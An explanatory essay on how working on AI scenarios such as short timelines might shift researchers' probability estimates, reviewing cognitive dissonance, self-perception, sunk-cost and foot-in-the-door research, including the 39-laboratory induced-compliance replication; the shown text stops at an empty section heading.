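# How acting on an AI scenario can lead researchers to believe it: the psychological evidence

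## What it means for action to change belief, and the four proposed mechanisms

People's actions can change their beliefs. Social psychologists have studied this effect since the 1950s, mostly through experiments in which people argue for a position, work hard for something or put money into it, and then report what they think. The effect matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI researchers prepare for events they do not expect. A researcher may doubt that AI systems will ever seize control from humans (an "AI takeover") and still spend her career trying to prevent it, because the work would matter a great deal if she were wrong. She may also doubt *short timelines*, the view that AI able to replace human experts at most work will arrive within a few years, and still prepare for them. Years of such work might not change how likely she thinks these events are, or might raise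 her estimate even though she has learned nothing new about AI. Most of the relevant evidence comes from students, gamblers, debaters and religious believers, with little from AI researchers.

### Believing a scenario and planning for it

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability she assigns to it. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 20% in short timelines, and thinks an hour of her work does five times as much good if timelines are short as it does if they are long. Short timelines are then a *high-leverage scenario* for her, one in which her work would make an unusually large difference. To divide her attention, she multiplies each probability by the leverage and works out the share:

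0.2 × 5 / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 1 / 1.8 ≈ 56%

The 56% is her *decision weight*, the share of attention she gives the scenario in her planning after accounting for how much her work would matter in it. She can, without contradiction, plan mainly for short timelines and think the odds are four to one against them.

*Belief drift* is a change in credence that comes from acting on a scenario rather than from evidence about it. Here, the 20% would move towards the 56%, and even a rise to 25% would count.

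In odds, the researcher starts with a credence of 1 to 4 and multiplies by five to get a decision weight of 5 to 4, or 56%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, also multiplies odds, but by the strength of new evidence. If her credence itself drifted up to 56%, she would in effect have treated the importance of her work as fairly strong evidence for the scenario. If she then applied her multiplier of five to the new credence, she would count the leverage twice, and her decision weight would reach 86%.

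Multiplier, a blog that covers AI, published such a calculation in June 2026. It starts from rough figures by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, on the grounds that fewer people are working on the problem now and that it is easier to aim work at a near future. It also cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. These changes raise the share before 2029 from 15% to 44%, though the post concedes that the multipliers may be totally wrong. It also cites Greenblatt's credence that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, which is about 25%. The three percentages cover roughly the same period, but only the 25% is a probability that something will happen, so a careless reader could confuse them even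 if no psychological mechanism were involved.

Leverage does not always favour the early scenario. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares timelines from two to ten years, deliberately leaving their probabilities aside. It puts the highest leverage at the short end for people who can work on takeover risk immediately, and at the long end for funders, since large sums take time to spend well. A funder who had the same 20% credence in short timelines but thought her money did half as much good under them would give them a decision weight of 11%, and drift would pull her estimate down. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* recommends that people specialise in different timelines according to their position, even when their credences are identical. If drift is real and large, colleagues who followed this advice would start out in agreement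 but disagree some years later, because each would have come to give more credence to the timeline he or she worked on.

### Four mechanisms

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory holds that this discomfort pushes people to change one of them. The researcher might feel a conflict between "timelines are probably long" and "I turned down a secure job because they may be short". She cannot undo the refusal but can revise her opinion, so the theory predicts that she will come to think short timelines more likely. Many accounts add that she must have chosen freely, though a replication described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* found no effect of choice.

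*Self-perception* means working out one's own attitude by observing one's behaviour, as an outsider would. It needs no discomfort. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed the theory in 1965. EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, an encyclopedia entry, sets out its two postulates. People learn their own attitudes partly by inferring them from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, and they rely on this inference to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. An outsider who saw the researcher's calendar, with more than half the hours on short timelines, would probably guess that she considers them likelier than not. If she never formed a firm estimate of her own, she may read the calendar the same way. But an outsider who knew about the multiplier of five could divide it out and recover the 20%.

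*Effort justification* is valuing something more because one suffered or worked hard for it. It first affects how much a person values something, not how likely she thinks it is. After three hard years, the researcher should think more highly of her field and the people in it. Her credence in the scenario changes only if she also engages in *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning steered by the conclusion one would like to reach. She has a motive to find the scenario likely because her work would then look more worthwhile. Of two researchers with the same duties, the one who gave up more to take the job should therefore move further toward believing the scenario.

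*Sunk commitment* is a past investment of money, time or reputation that a person cannot recover but that still influences her judgement. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, attribute this influence to a wish not to appear wasteful. It usually leads people to carry on with a failing project, but Arkes and Blumer found that it also affected probability estimates. Students imagined running an airline company deciding whether to fund an aircraft invisible to radar when a competitor was already selling a better one. On average, students who read that the project was 90% complete gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% among those who read that work had not begun. By analogy, a researcher who gave up a degree because she expected AI soon should grow more confident that it will come soon, as long as a late arrival would make the sacrifice look foolish.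 The effect should be weak if her work keeps its value either way. For example, Forethought notes that direct work on short timelines also builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

These mechanisms can affect anyone, not only people who worry about AI. An engineer who builds AI systems but thinks AI might cause a disaster would feel less conflict if they came to see disaster as less likely. A commentator who has published sceptical views for ten years has a reputation tied to that scepticism.

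### Where the predictions part

All four mechanisms can raise the researcher's 20% estimate, so a rise alone doesn't favor one over another. Their differences appear when the circumstances vary.

One such variation is how clearly she remembers her original opinion. Greenwald (1975) sets out the opposing predictions. If she has that opinion clearly in mind, dissonance theory predicts more change, because she is more aware that her behaviour conflicts with it. Self-perception theory predicts less, because she already knows what she thinks and doesn't need to infer it from her behaviour. Writing "20%" above one's desk as a precaution should therefore work against self-perception, but it could make the drift worse if dissonance is the cause.

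Effort justification and sunk commitment can also occur separately, because the first depends on what a researcher has endured and the second on what would be wasted if the scenario were wrong. A researcher with a pleasant, well-paid post has little effort to justify, but she may have staked her name on a date. Another may have suffered for years in work that would be useful in any future, so he has much effort to justify but almost no sunk commitment. Arkes and Blumer make a related distinction with two friends who hold tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket and the other paid twelve dollars. Dissonance theory can explain why a person who sits through the snow enjoys the game more afterwards. It does not explain why the friend who paid is keener to go, unless paying was itself a form of suffering, which Arkes and Blumer think most unlikely. They also doubt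 that self-perception explains it, since hardly anyone continues an investment after concluding that he is the sort of person who continues it.

### Innocent explanations, and what random assignment removes

Suppose a survey found that people who work on short AI timelines give them a 50% probability on average, while people in neighbouring fields give them 20%. Drift would produce this gap, but so would three processes that involve no error.

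The gap may be a *selection effect*: people who already thought short timelines likely chose to work on them, and those who changed their minds left. It may come from learning on the job. Someone who studies AI progress every day sees evidence that others miss, and her credence ought to respond to it. Or it may reflect reasonable deference to colleagues, whose opinions are evidence when they know things she does not. (Deference is only as good as the independence of the opinions behind it. If the colleagues have drifted, or are all deferring to one another, she takes on their error in good faith.)

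Randomly assigning researchers to scenarios deals with selection, because the groups then start with the same average credence, apart from chance, and prior belief cannot explain a later gap. Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, report both a self-selected and a randomised comparison from one experiment. They gave the aircraft problem to students and kept 230 in the analysis. The students who chose to invest put the chance of success at 0.62 on average, against 0.47 for those who declined. Deciding may not have caused that gap, because students who liked the project's chances from the start would tend to invest. But Arkes and Hutzel had also randomised the order of the questions. Students who gave their estimate after making the decision averaged 0.57, and those who gave it before averaged 0.50. Only this second gap can show an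 effect of deciding, and it is about half the size of the first.

Arkes and Hutzel read the rise as rationalisation of the decision to invest. But students who declined to invest had no reason to talk the project up afterwards. If rationalisation were the full explanation, the rise should have appeared mainly among the investors, and the analysis found no significant interaction of that kind.

Random assignment does not remove learning or deference. A researcher randomly assigned to work on short timelines will still read the literature on them and spend time with the people who wrote it. To isolate drift, an experiment must also give both groups the same information, which short laboratory studies usually do but studies lasting months usually do not. Self-persuasion, which is coming to believe a position by producing arguments for it, is close to the border between drift and learning, since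 the arguments may be good even when the search for them was one-sided.

### How to read an effect size

Studies of attitude change use many scales, so psychologists convert the results to a common unit, *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, notes that 0.2 is customarily called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but warns that these labels are arbitrary. A more intuitive measure is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. With no effect, this is 50%. For normally distributed scores, it is about 56% at d = 0.2, 64% at d = 0.5 and 71% at d = 0.8, so the two groups mostly overlap even when the effect is "large".

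To convert these effect sizes into percentage points for the researcher, assume, purely for illustration, that credences in short timelines among her peers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An effect of 0.2 would then move her from 20% to 23%, and an effect of 0.5 would move her to between 27% and 28%. Moving her all the way to 56% would require a d of 2.4, which is far larger than psychologists normally find. The drift that experiments could plausibly support is therefore a few percentage points. A single laboratory session cannot show whether small effects add up over years.

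### Five questions for every case

1. **Was the action assigned at random?** If people chose it themselves, selection remains a live explanation however large the gap.

2. **Was liking, attitude or probability measured?** Drift concerns probability, and a person can grow fond of her work without thinking its premise any likelier. The two can respond very differently. In Arkes and Hutzel's experiment the size of the sunk cost accounted for about 4% of the variation in whether students invested, but only 1.6% of the variation in their estimates of success.

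3. **How large was the effect in the best study?** The first published result is often too large. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes attempts to replicate 164 papers, of which 49% succeeded by the most common criterion. The effects, expressed as correlations, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, or very roughly from a d of 0.5 to one of 0.2. A large study with a plan registered in advance therefore deserves more weight than a famous one.

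4. **Were the participants experts?** Expertise could work in either direction. Experts tend to have firmer prior opinions, which should protect them from self-perception, but they also have more reputation to lose. Formal instruction may not help much. Arkes and Blumer had students imagine that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend and had to give one up. Of 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs that same semester, 20 chose the dearer trip over the one they expected to enjoy more. Among 61 psychology students with no economics, 22 did.

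5. **Does the result apply to someone who knows she acts for reasons of leverage?** Participants in most experiments have no such reason ready. The researcher does, and it ought to weaken two of the mechanisms: it removes the inconsistency that dissonance requires, and it explains her behaviour without any appeal to a high credence. It does not refund her costs or rescue a wasted investment, so effort justification and sunk commitment could operate all the same. The protection also depends on her keeping the reason in mind. She may have done the calculation once, when she took the job, and gone to the office every day since.

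## Writing arguments for a position one rejects: cognitive dissonance in 39 laboratories

Most research on cognitive dissonance uses a design called *induced compliance*. An experimenter gets people to say or write something they do not believe, and then asks what they believe. The largest dissonance experiment to date, the 39-laboratory replication mentioned earlier, used this design. It found no effect of free choice, although participants did shift slightly towards the view they had argued for.

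### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave 71 male students at Stanford University two dull tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour giving 48 pegs a quarter turn, over and over. The experimenter then told most of the students that his regular assistant was away, and offered them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, a woman who was secretly his accomplice, that the tasks had been fun. A control group told nobody anything. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student belonged to asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

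One might expect the larger payment to change more minds. Festinger and Carlsmith predicted the opposite. They let D stand for the sum of a person's thoughts that clash with what he said, and C for the sum of those that fit with it. The amount of dissonance then depends on

D / (D + C)

"I was bored" belongs in D and the payment belongs in C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boredom has a weight of 4, a one-dollar payment 1 and a twenty-dollar payment 16. The fraction is then 4/5 for the student paid one dollar and 4/20 for the student paid twenty. Neither can take back what he said, but either can decide that the pegs were not so dull, and the student paid one dollar has more reason to do so.

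As predicted, the one-dollar group gave the highest ratings, averaging +1.35, compared with −0.05 for the twenty-dollar group and −0.45 for the control group. The difference between the two paid groups corresponds to a d of roughly 0.7.

That is modest evidence because the analysis included only 20 students per group, and the exclusions weaken it further. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Some had become suspicious, some had refused the job, and two from the one-dollar group had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. People who won't say what they don't believe are probably also hard to persuade, so removing more of them from one group could produce part of the difference.

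### From payment to free choice

Later researchers replaced the payment with a choice. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the version that became standard. All participants write a short essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to refuse, and tells the other half to write. The instruction has the same effect as the twenty dollars, because "I was told to" counts towards C. People who believe they could have refused have no such excuse, so they should change their minds more.

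Croyle and Cooper (1983), in *Dissonance Arousal*, ran a typical experiment with 30 male students at Princeton who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten wrote arguments for the ban after being reminded that they could decline, ten were told to write arguments for it, and ten freely wrote arguments against it. On a 31-point scale, the first group moved 7.2 points towards the position in their essays, and the other two moved 2.5 and 2.4 points. The difference corresponds to a d of 2.40, which happens to be the size needed to move the researcher from her credence of 20% to her decision weight of 56%. Typical effects in social psychology are nearer 0.4.

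In a second experiment in the same article, Croyle and Cooper repeated the procedure with electrodes attached to the students. Those who had freely argued for the ban showed more signs of arousal in their skin conductance, but they did not change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper suggest that the students blamed the recording equipment for their tension. In *Dissonance and the pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) had already found that the effect of choice almost vanished when students believed a pill was making them tense.

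### The same essay in 19 countries

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first Princeton experiment on a much larger scale. The team recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries, and reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before data collection. The unpopular policy was nearly always a rise in tuition fees, but in Bergen it was harder exams and in Tehran it was classes at six in the morning.

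At 37 of the laboratories, students rated their agreement with the policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) at least a week before the experiment, and answered other questions about student life. In the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering the policy. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups wrote arguments for the policy, one after a reminder that taking part was voluntary and the other on instruction. The third group, also free to decline, suggested other topics for future committees to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated the policy again.

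The neutral essay improved on the Princeton design, because Croyle and Cooper's comparison group had argued for what they already believed, which may strengthen a belief. Vaidis and colleagues kept students who disobeyed the essay instructions in their main analysis, since those with the firmest opinions are the most likely to disobey. They excluded students who had guessed the purpose of the study or did not expect to be at the same university the next year, along with one laboratory where more than half of the participants dropped out. That left 3,822 students for comparing attitudes after the essay and 2,724 for comparing how much attitudes changed.

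| Average rating | Argued for policy, free choice | Argued for policy, instructed | Neutral essay, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, students rated twice | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

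The reminder made students feel much freer to decline (d = 0.77), but those who received it were no more favourable to the policy afterwards than students who wrote on instruction (d = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). The effect was 0.02 when comparing changes in attitude, and also 0.02 when excluding students who had disobeyed. Vaidis and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect an effect of 0.20, less than a tenth of the Princeton figure.

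Students who freely argued for the policy favoured it more afterwards than those who wrote a neutral essay (d = 0.26, or 0.31 for the change in attitude). Vaidis and colleagues found that the results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

The essay writers still opposed the policy on average, finishing at about 2.6 on a scale whose midpoint is 5. Nearly half of their one-point change would probably have happened anyway, because the students who wrote about something else also moved by 0.47. Those students had read the same announcement, and ratings that start so close to the bottom of a scale have little room to fall. A study that tracked researchers' credences through a project without a comparison group could mistakenly count every change as an effect of the work.

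### Discomfort that does not predict the change

If free choice does not matter, it is less clear why the essay changed attitudes at all. One answer is that the essay caused dissonance, which does not require free choice. Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency, and arguing for a fee rise one opposes is inconsistent whether or not one had a choice. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. At first sight, the ratings of discomfort support it too. Both groups that argued for the policy reported feeling more uncomfortable than the neutral group, and considerably more conflicted (d of about 0.6 for feeling conflicted).

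But if discomfort had driven the change, the most uncomfortable students should have moved furthest. Instead, among those who freely argued for the policy, students who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted were *less* favourable to it afterwards. Adjusting for discomfort also widened the gap between this group and the neutral group, when it should have narrowed it. A defender of dissonance theory can reply that the students rated their feelings after they rated the policy, so those who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then. Alternatively, the students who hated the policy most may have found the essay most unpleasant and been the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate these explanations.

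Self-perception theory explains the results no better. Vaidis and colleagues take the discomfort ratings as evidence against it, since it explains opinion change without discomfort. That inference may be hasty, because an unpleasant task can leave people uneasy even if the unease has nothing to do with their change of opinion. The lack of a choice effect is a bigger problem. Self-perception theory also predicts a larger change under free choice, because an outsider would learn little about a student's opinion from an essay the student had been told to write.

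Self-persuasion fits the pattern more easily. Students who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for a fee rise may find one or two of them convincing, whether or not they chose to write. The experiment cannot confirm this, but of the three explanations, only self-persuasion requires neither choice nor discomfort.

### Was the choice manipulation strong enough?

The main criticism is that the students who were told to write still felt free enough to experience dissonance. They rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two psychologists who work on dissonance, argue that both groups should therefore change their attitudes, so the lack of a difference between them proves little. They repeat the point in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a *New Yorker* article that questioned whether cognitive dissonance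 exists.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, the replication team's response to its critics, concede that felt freedom was higher than in most earlier work. However, they found nine earlier studies whose instructed groups had felt even freer, and psychologists had read those results as support for dissonance theory. The reminder also raised felt freedom by two points, so if attitude change grew steadily with felt freedom, some difference should have appeared. The objection therefore holds only if there is a threshold, somewhere below 4.44, beyond which extra freedom adds almost nothing to attitude change.

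Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the same data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, comparing students by how free they reported feeling instead of by their random assignment to free choice or instruction. Among students who had argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom had moved towards it. A second reanalysis, by David Lishner, also found that felt choice was associated with attitude change. Pauer and colleagues conclude that choice matters after all, and that reminding participants in a laboratory that they have a choice may no longer be a good way to vary it, now that people click through consent notices every day.

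This is the stronger criticism, but it relies on a comparison that was not randomized. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with firm opinions might feel less free when writing against them and be less likely to change them. They add that the relationship ran the other way in the neutral group, which dissonance theory does not explain. Students also rated their freedom after rating the policy, so someone who had just come round to a fee rise may have remembered the essay as more voluntary. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile as well, because the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues assumes a gradual relationship, while the first criticism requires a threshold.

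Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested in 2024 that masks and pandemic precautions gave students something else to blame for their tension, that the essays were too long, and that a filler task at the start distracted them. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if students had blamed the masks, the effect of the essay should also have disappeared, and it did not. They add that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so if a brief filler task can prevent dissonance, dissonance should rarely occur outside the laboratory. Their point about the filler task matters for AI researchers, who answer emails and attend meetings between papers.

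The 2026 article adds that the Princeton procedure was a poor choice for a replication, because it had changed attitudes in only one of its two original experiments. That is true, although the experiment that failed was the one with electrodes. But if the procedure is so unreliable, the original success also deserves less trust. Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?* argues more generally that if small changes in circumstances can wipe out an effect, the original studies should often have failed to find it too, yet journals have published almost nothing but successes. Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann, in a third commentary that Sleegers and colleagues cite, note that failed replications usually fail in much the same way at every site, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on local conditions.

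Small samples and selective publication would explain that record. Sleegers and colleagues looked up 104 earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 participants per condition. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. An experiment needs about 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology, and none of the earlier experiments had that many. When samples are this small, the experiments that reach statistical significance are mostly those that overestimate the effect.

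None of this disproves dissonance theory, as Sleegers and colleagues acknowledge. Buttlar and colleagues point to a successful registered replication of work on the "meat paradox", the conflict people feel when they care about animals but eat them. A preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, responds to the 39-laboratory replication with evidence from outside the laboratory, including military conscription. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a registered plan to reanalyse the students' data and test whether the effects vary with culture and with how people define themselves.

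In 2025 Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o changed its stated attitudes after writing essays for or against Vladimir Putin, and that the change was larger when the prompt had offered a choice of essay. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggest that this may be the best proof of the effect in humans, because the model learned the tendency from them. Critics attributed the result to the essay remaining in the model's context window, the text it takes into account when it answers. The researchers reject that explanation in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), citing new data. Even if they are right, the model was also trained on decades of textbooks that describe the choice effect, so it could reproduce the pattern whether or not people show it.

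### What would have to clash in a researcher's mind

Unlike the students, who argued for a position they rejected, the safety researcher works on a scenario she considers possible. As long as she remembers the leverage, her work does not conflict with her credence of 20%. In Festinger and Carlsmith's fraction, the leverage adds a lot to C, the consonant cognitions.

Dissonance would therefore have to come from somewhere else, most likely from what she says in public. Suppose a funder finds her proposal more exciting without the word "if", so she tells the funder that AI will replace most experts within three years, though she privately thinks the chance is one in five. She has now done roughly what the Stanford students did in the waiting room, and the leverage of her research only partly excuses it. A colleague who always writes "if timelines are short" has no such contradiction to reconcile.

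The researcher's view of herself could be another source of dissonance. Dickerson and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, draw on a version of the theory in which dissonance arises when people act against their view of themselves as good, moral and competent. On that version, she might doubt her good sense after turning down a secure job, even if the calculation behind her decision was sound.

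Even then, her credence need not change. In experiments on dissonance, people have played down the importance of an inconsistency or denied responsibility for it. The researcher could also decide that her work is even more valuable than she had supposed. If she raised her multiplier from five to eight without good reason, her decision weight would rise from 56% to 67% while her credence stayed at 20%. That would be a bias but not belief drift, and a survey of probabilities alone would not detect it.

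An engineer who helps to build AI systems and thinks they might cause a disaster has a more direct conflict, because the danger is a reason to stop. By Festinger and Carlsmith's reasoning, a very high salary would work like the twenty dollars in their experiment, giving the engineer enough reason to continue without playing down the danger. The engineers under most pressure to play it down would be those paid just enough to stay, contrary to the usual suspicion that money buys opinions. The 39 laboratories varied choice, not pay, so they did not test this prediction.

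The replication gives no support to the idea that a researcher who chose to work on short timelines is more prone to drift towards believing in them than one whose manager assigned the topic. A laboratory that assigns scenarios to its staff should therefore not expect this to protect their judgement. The same holds for a columnist whose editor commissions sceptical pieces about AI.

The size of the drift is harder to predict. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as assumed earlier, a d of 0.26 would move the researcher from 20% to about 24%. Her shift could be smaller, because the students rated whether their university *should* raise fees, not whether it would, and a judgement about what is desirable may change more easily than an estimate of a date. The students were also thinking up arguments that many of them had probably never considered, whereas a researcher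 in her third year on a topic has heard most of the arguments already. Her shift could also be larger, because she will make the case hundreds of times and starts out far less opposed to it than the students were.

Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the essay, so their data don't show whether the shift lasted until the next day. If such shifts fade, a researcher who writes about an AI scenario for years might stay a few points above her considered estimate but rise no further. If they last and each new paper adds to them, the total shift could be much larger than any produced by a five-minute essay.

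## Inferring an opinion from one's own behaviour: self-perception experiments

Self-perception theory fits the researcher's case better than dissonance theory because it explains how behaviour can shift an opinion even when the two do not conflict.

### Bem's observers

*Self-Perception: An Alternative Interpretation of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena* (1967) reinterprets the dissonance experiments using the theory Bem had introduced two years earlier. In his account, a person whose internal cues are weak infers her opinion from her behaviour and its circumstances. When a payment or an order would have made almost anyone act the same way, she discounts the behaviour because it reveals little about her. If she finds no such cause, she concludes that she acted out of conviction.

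A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the discounting step. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the researcher does or does not expect short timelines. If 30% of believers but only 5% of doubters would take her job, the fact that she took it multiplies the odds that she is a believer by six, and the outsider should be 86% sure that she is one. If the outsider then learns that the job has unusual leverage, and that 25% of doubters would take it for that reason, the factor falls to 1.2 and the outsider's confidence should fall to 55%. Bem claims that people with weak internal cues infer their own beliefs in much the same way.

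His 1965 experiments tested this with coloured lights. Students answered questions about themselves, truthfully when one light was on and falsely when the other was. Then, with one of the lights on, they said aloud, as instructed, that certain cartoons were funny or unfunny. They later agreed more with what they had said under the "truth" light, although they had chosen neither the words nor the light.

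In the 1967 article, Bem had 75 students listen to a recording about Bob Downing, a student who had done two dull tasks like those in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. The control group heard only about the tasks. The others also learned that Bob had accepted either one dollar or twenty to praise the tasks to the next participant, and heard him do it. All the students then estimated how much Bob had enjoyed the tasks, on the original experiment's scale from −5 to +5. Their average estimate was +0.52 if he had received one dollar, −1.96 if he had received twenty and −1.56 in the control group. The one-dollar estimate was the highest, as in the original experiment, even though the listeners had told no lie that could make them uncomfortable.

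This shows only that inference could produce the result. An observer can predict that a hungry man will eat without being hungry herself. Jones and colleagues objected in 1968 that Bem's observers knew less than the participants, who had presumably known their own opinions beforehand. When observers learned more about those initial opinions, they no longer reproduced the dissonance results.

Bem and McConnell (1970) answered that participants forget their initial opinions too. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites their finding that people remember their earlier attitudes as similar to their present ones, even just after changing them. If the same is true of credences, a researcher who drifts from 20% to 30% may sincerely report that she has always said 30%. Her memory would then be poor evidence that her credence had not drifted, and only a dated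 record could show whether it had.

Chaiken and Baldwin (1981) tested Bem's condition that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when internal cues are weak. They worded a questionnaire so that some students would recall environmentally friendly things they had done and others would recall unfriendly ones. Students whose feelings and beliefs about the environment were inconsistent then described themselves as more environmentalist if they had been led to recall friendly acts, and less so if they had been led to recall unfriendly ones. Students with consistent views showed little of this effect. By analogy, an engineer or policy specialist who has worked on short timelines for years without settling on a number should be more susceptible than a forecaster with a firm estimate.

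### Positions a person already accepts

Bem's theory doesn't easily explain the experiment in which a pill that supposedly caused tension removed the effect of choice. If tension played no part in changing the students' minds, giving them another explanation for feeling tense should have made no difference. Vaidis and colleagues also found more discomfort among students who argued against their own opinions.

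In *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Fazio, Zanna and Cooper argued that dissonance explains attitude change after a person endorses a position she finds objectionable (one in her *latitude of rejection*), while self-perception explains it after she endorses a position she finds acceptable (one in her *latitude of acceptance*), even if it is not quite her own.

To test this, they had people commit to endorsing a position they either accepted or rejected, with high or low choice, and gave some of them an external stimulus to blame for any tension. When people rejected the position, those with high choice who could blame the stimulus changed their attitudes no more than those with low choice. When people accepted the position, those with high choice changed their attitudes more than those with low choice, even if they could blame the stimulus. This is the expected result if attitude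 change depends on discomfort only when people endorse a position they reject.

Ronis and Greenwald disputed the scheme in a comment, *Dissonance theory revised again*. In their reply, *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979), Fazio, Zanna and Cooper maintained that neither theory alone could explain the existing results. Their test measures attitude change by comparing high choice with low choice, but more recently the 39 laboratories found no effect of choice for positions that students rejected. This casts doubt on half of the 1977 pattern. The laboratories did not test positions that students accepted, so the half that matters for the researcher has not been tested at that scale.

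The statement "short timelines are a serious possibility" lies well within the researcher's latitude of acceptance, and most of her work commits her to nothing stronger. She therefore belongs on the self-perception side of this scheme, as does a columnist who finds AI risk somewhat overstated and says so in a weekly column. Either one's opinion could drift without any feeling of discomfort, so feeling at ease with their work would not show that it had left their opinion unchanged.

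It is less clear how far either could drift. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper studied positions people endorse, not probabilities. If the researcher considers anything from 10% to 35% a reasonable credence in short timelines, self-perception might move her towards the top of that range. The 56% implied by her calendar would be outside the range, where their scheme gives self-perception no role, so she could reach it only if her idea of what is reasonable also moved.

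### Small requests that lead to larger ones

Outside the laboratory, psychologists have often used self-perception to explain the *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In *Compliance Without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them eight questions about the soap they used. Three days later, they asked whether a team of five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. Of those who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

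In a second experiment, the large request was to put up a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Of the people asked with no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign about safe driving two weeks earlier. Nearly half of those who had only signed a petition to keep California beautiful also agreed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who say yes once may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

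Those results correspond to an effect size (d) of roughly 0.75 for the cupboards and 1.5 for the matching signs. Meta-analyses in the 1980s, beginning with Beaman and colleagues (1983), found average correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2, or a d of 0.2 to 0.4. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's. That project repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 compliance had dropped.

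Some details do favour self-perception. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham tested the theory in reverse, since someone who refuses a first request should infer that she is not very helpful. They asked 30 people to answer eight questions by telephone, which nearly everyone will do, and another 32 to answer fifty, which nearly everyone refuses. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer thirty questions. About 52% of the first group agreed, compared with 22% of the second and 33% of people who had received no earlier call.

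The effect also seems to require a first step that reveals something about the person. In an experiment with 151 people, reported in *Does a “Foot-in-the-Door” Get You in or out?*, Fish and Kaplan (1974) found that a first request demanding little effort made those who received it less willing to help later. According to the 2022 article *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, the conditions for the effect include feeling free to refuse and having no external reason to agree. Zuckerman and colleagues tested the second condition in 1979 by paying some people for a short telephone interview. Those people were less willing to give a longer interview than people who had done the short one unpaid.

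It is unclear whether a changed self-image causes the later agreement. Gorassini and Olson (1995) changed how helpful people thought they were, but this did not make those people more likely to agree to a later request. Dolinski (2009) reports a result that he calls a serious challenge to the self-perception explanation. The effect could have other causes, including a wish to appear consistent.

These experiments are better evidence about AI researchers' careers than about their beliefs. Freedman and Fraser, for example, did not ask whether people who agreed to put signs on their lawns had come to expect more road accidents. Someone who joins a weekend reading group on AI takeover may go on to write a paper and then take a job, with each step making the next more natural. She could do this because she has come to see herself as a person who works on takeover, without changing her mind about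 how likely it is.

### Rewards that weaken interest

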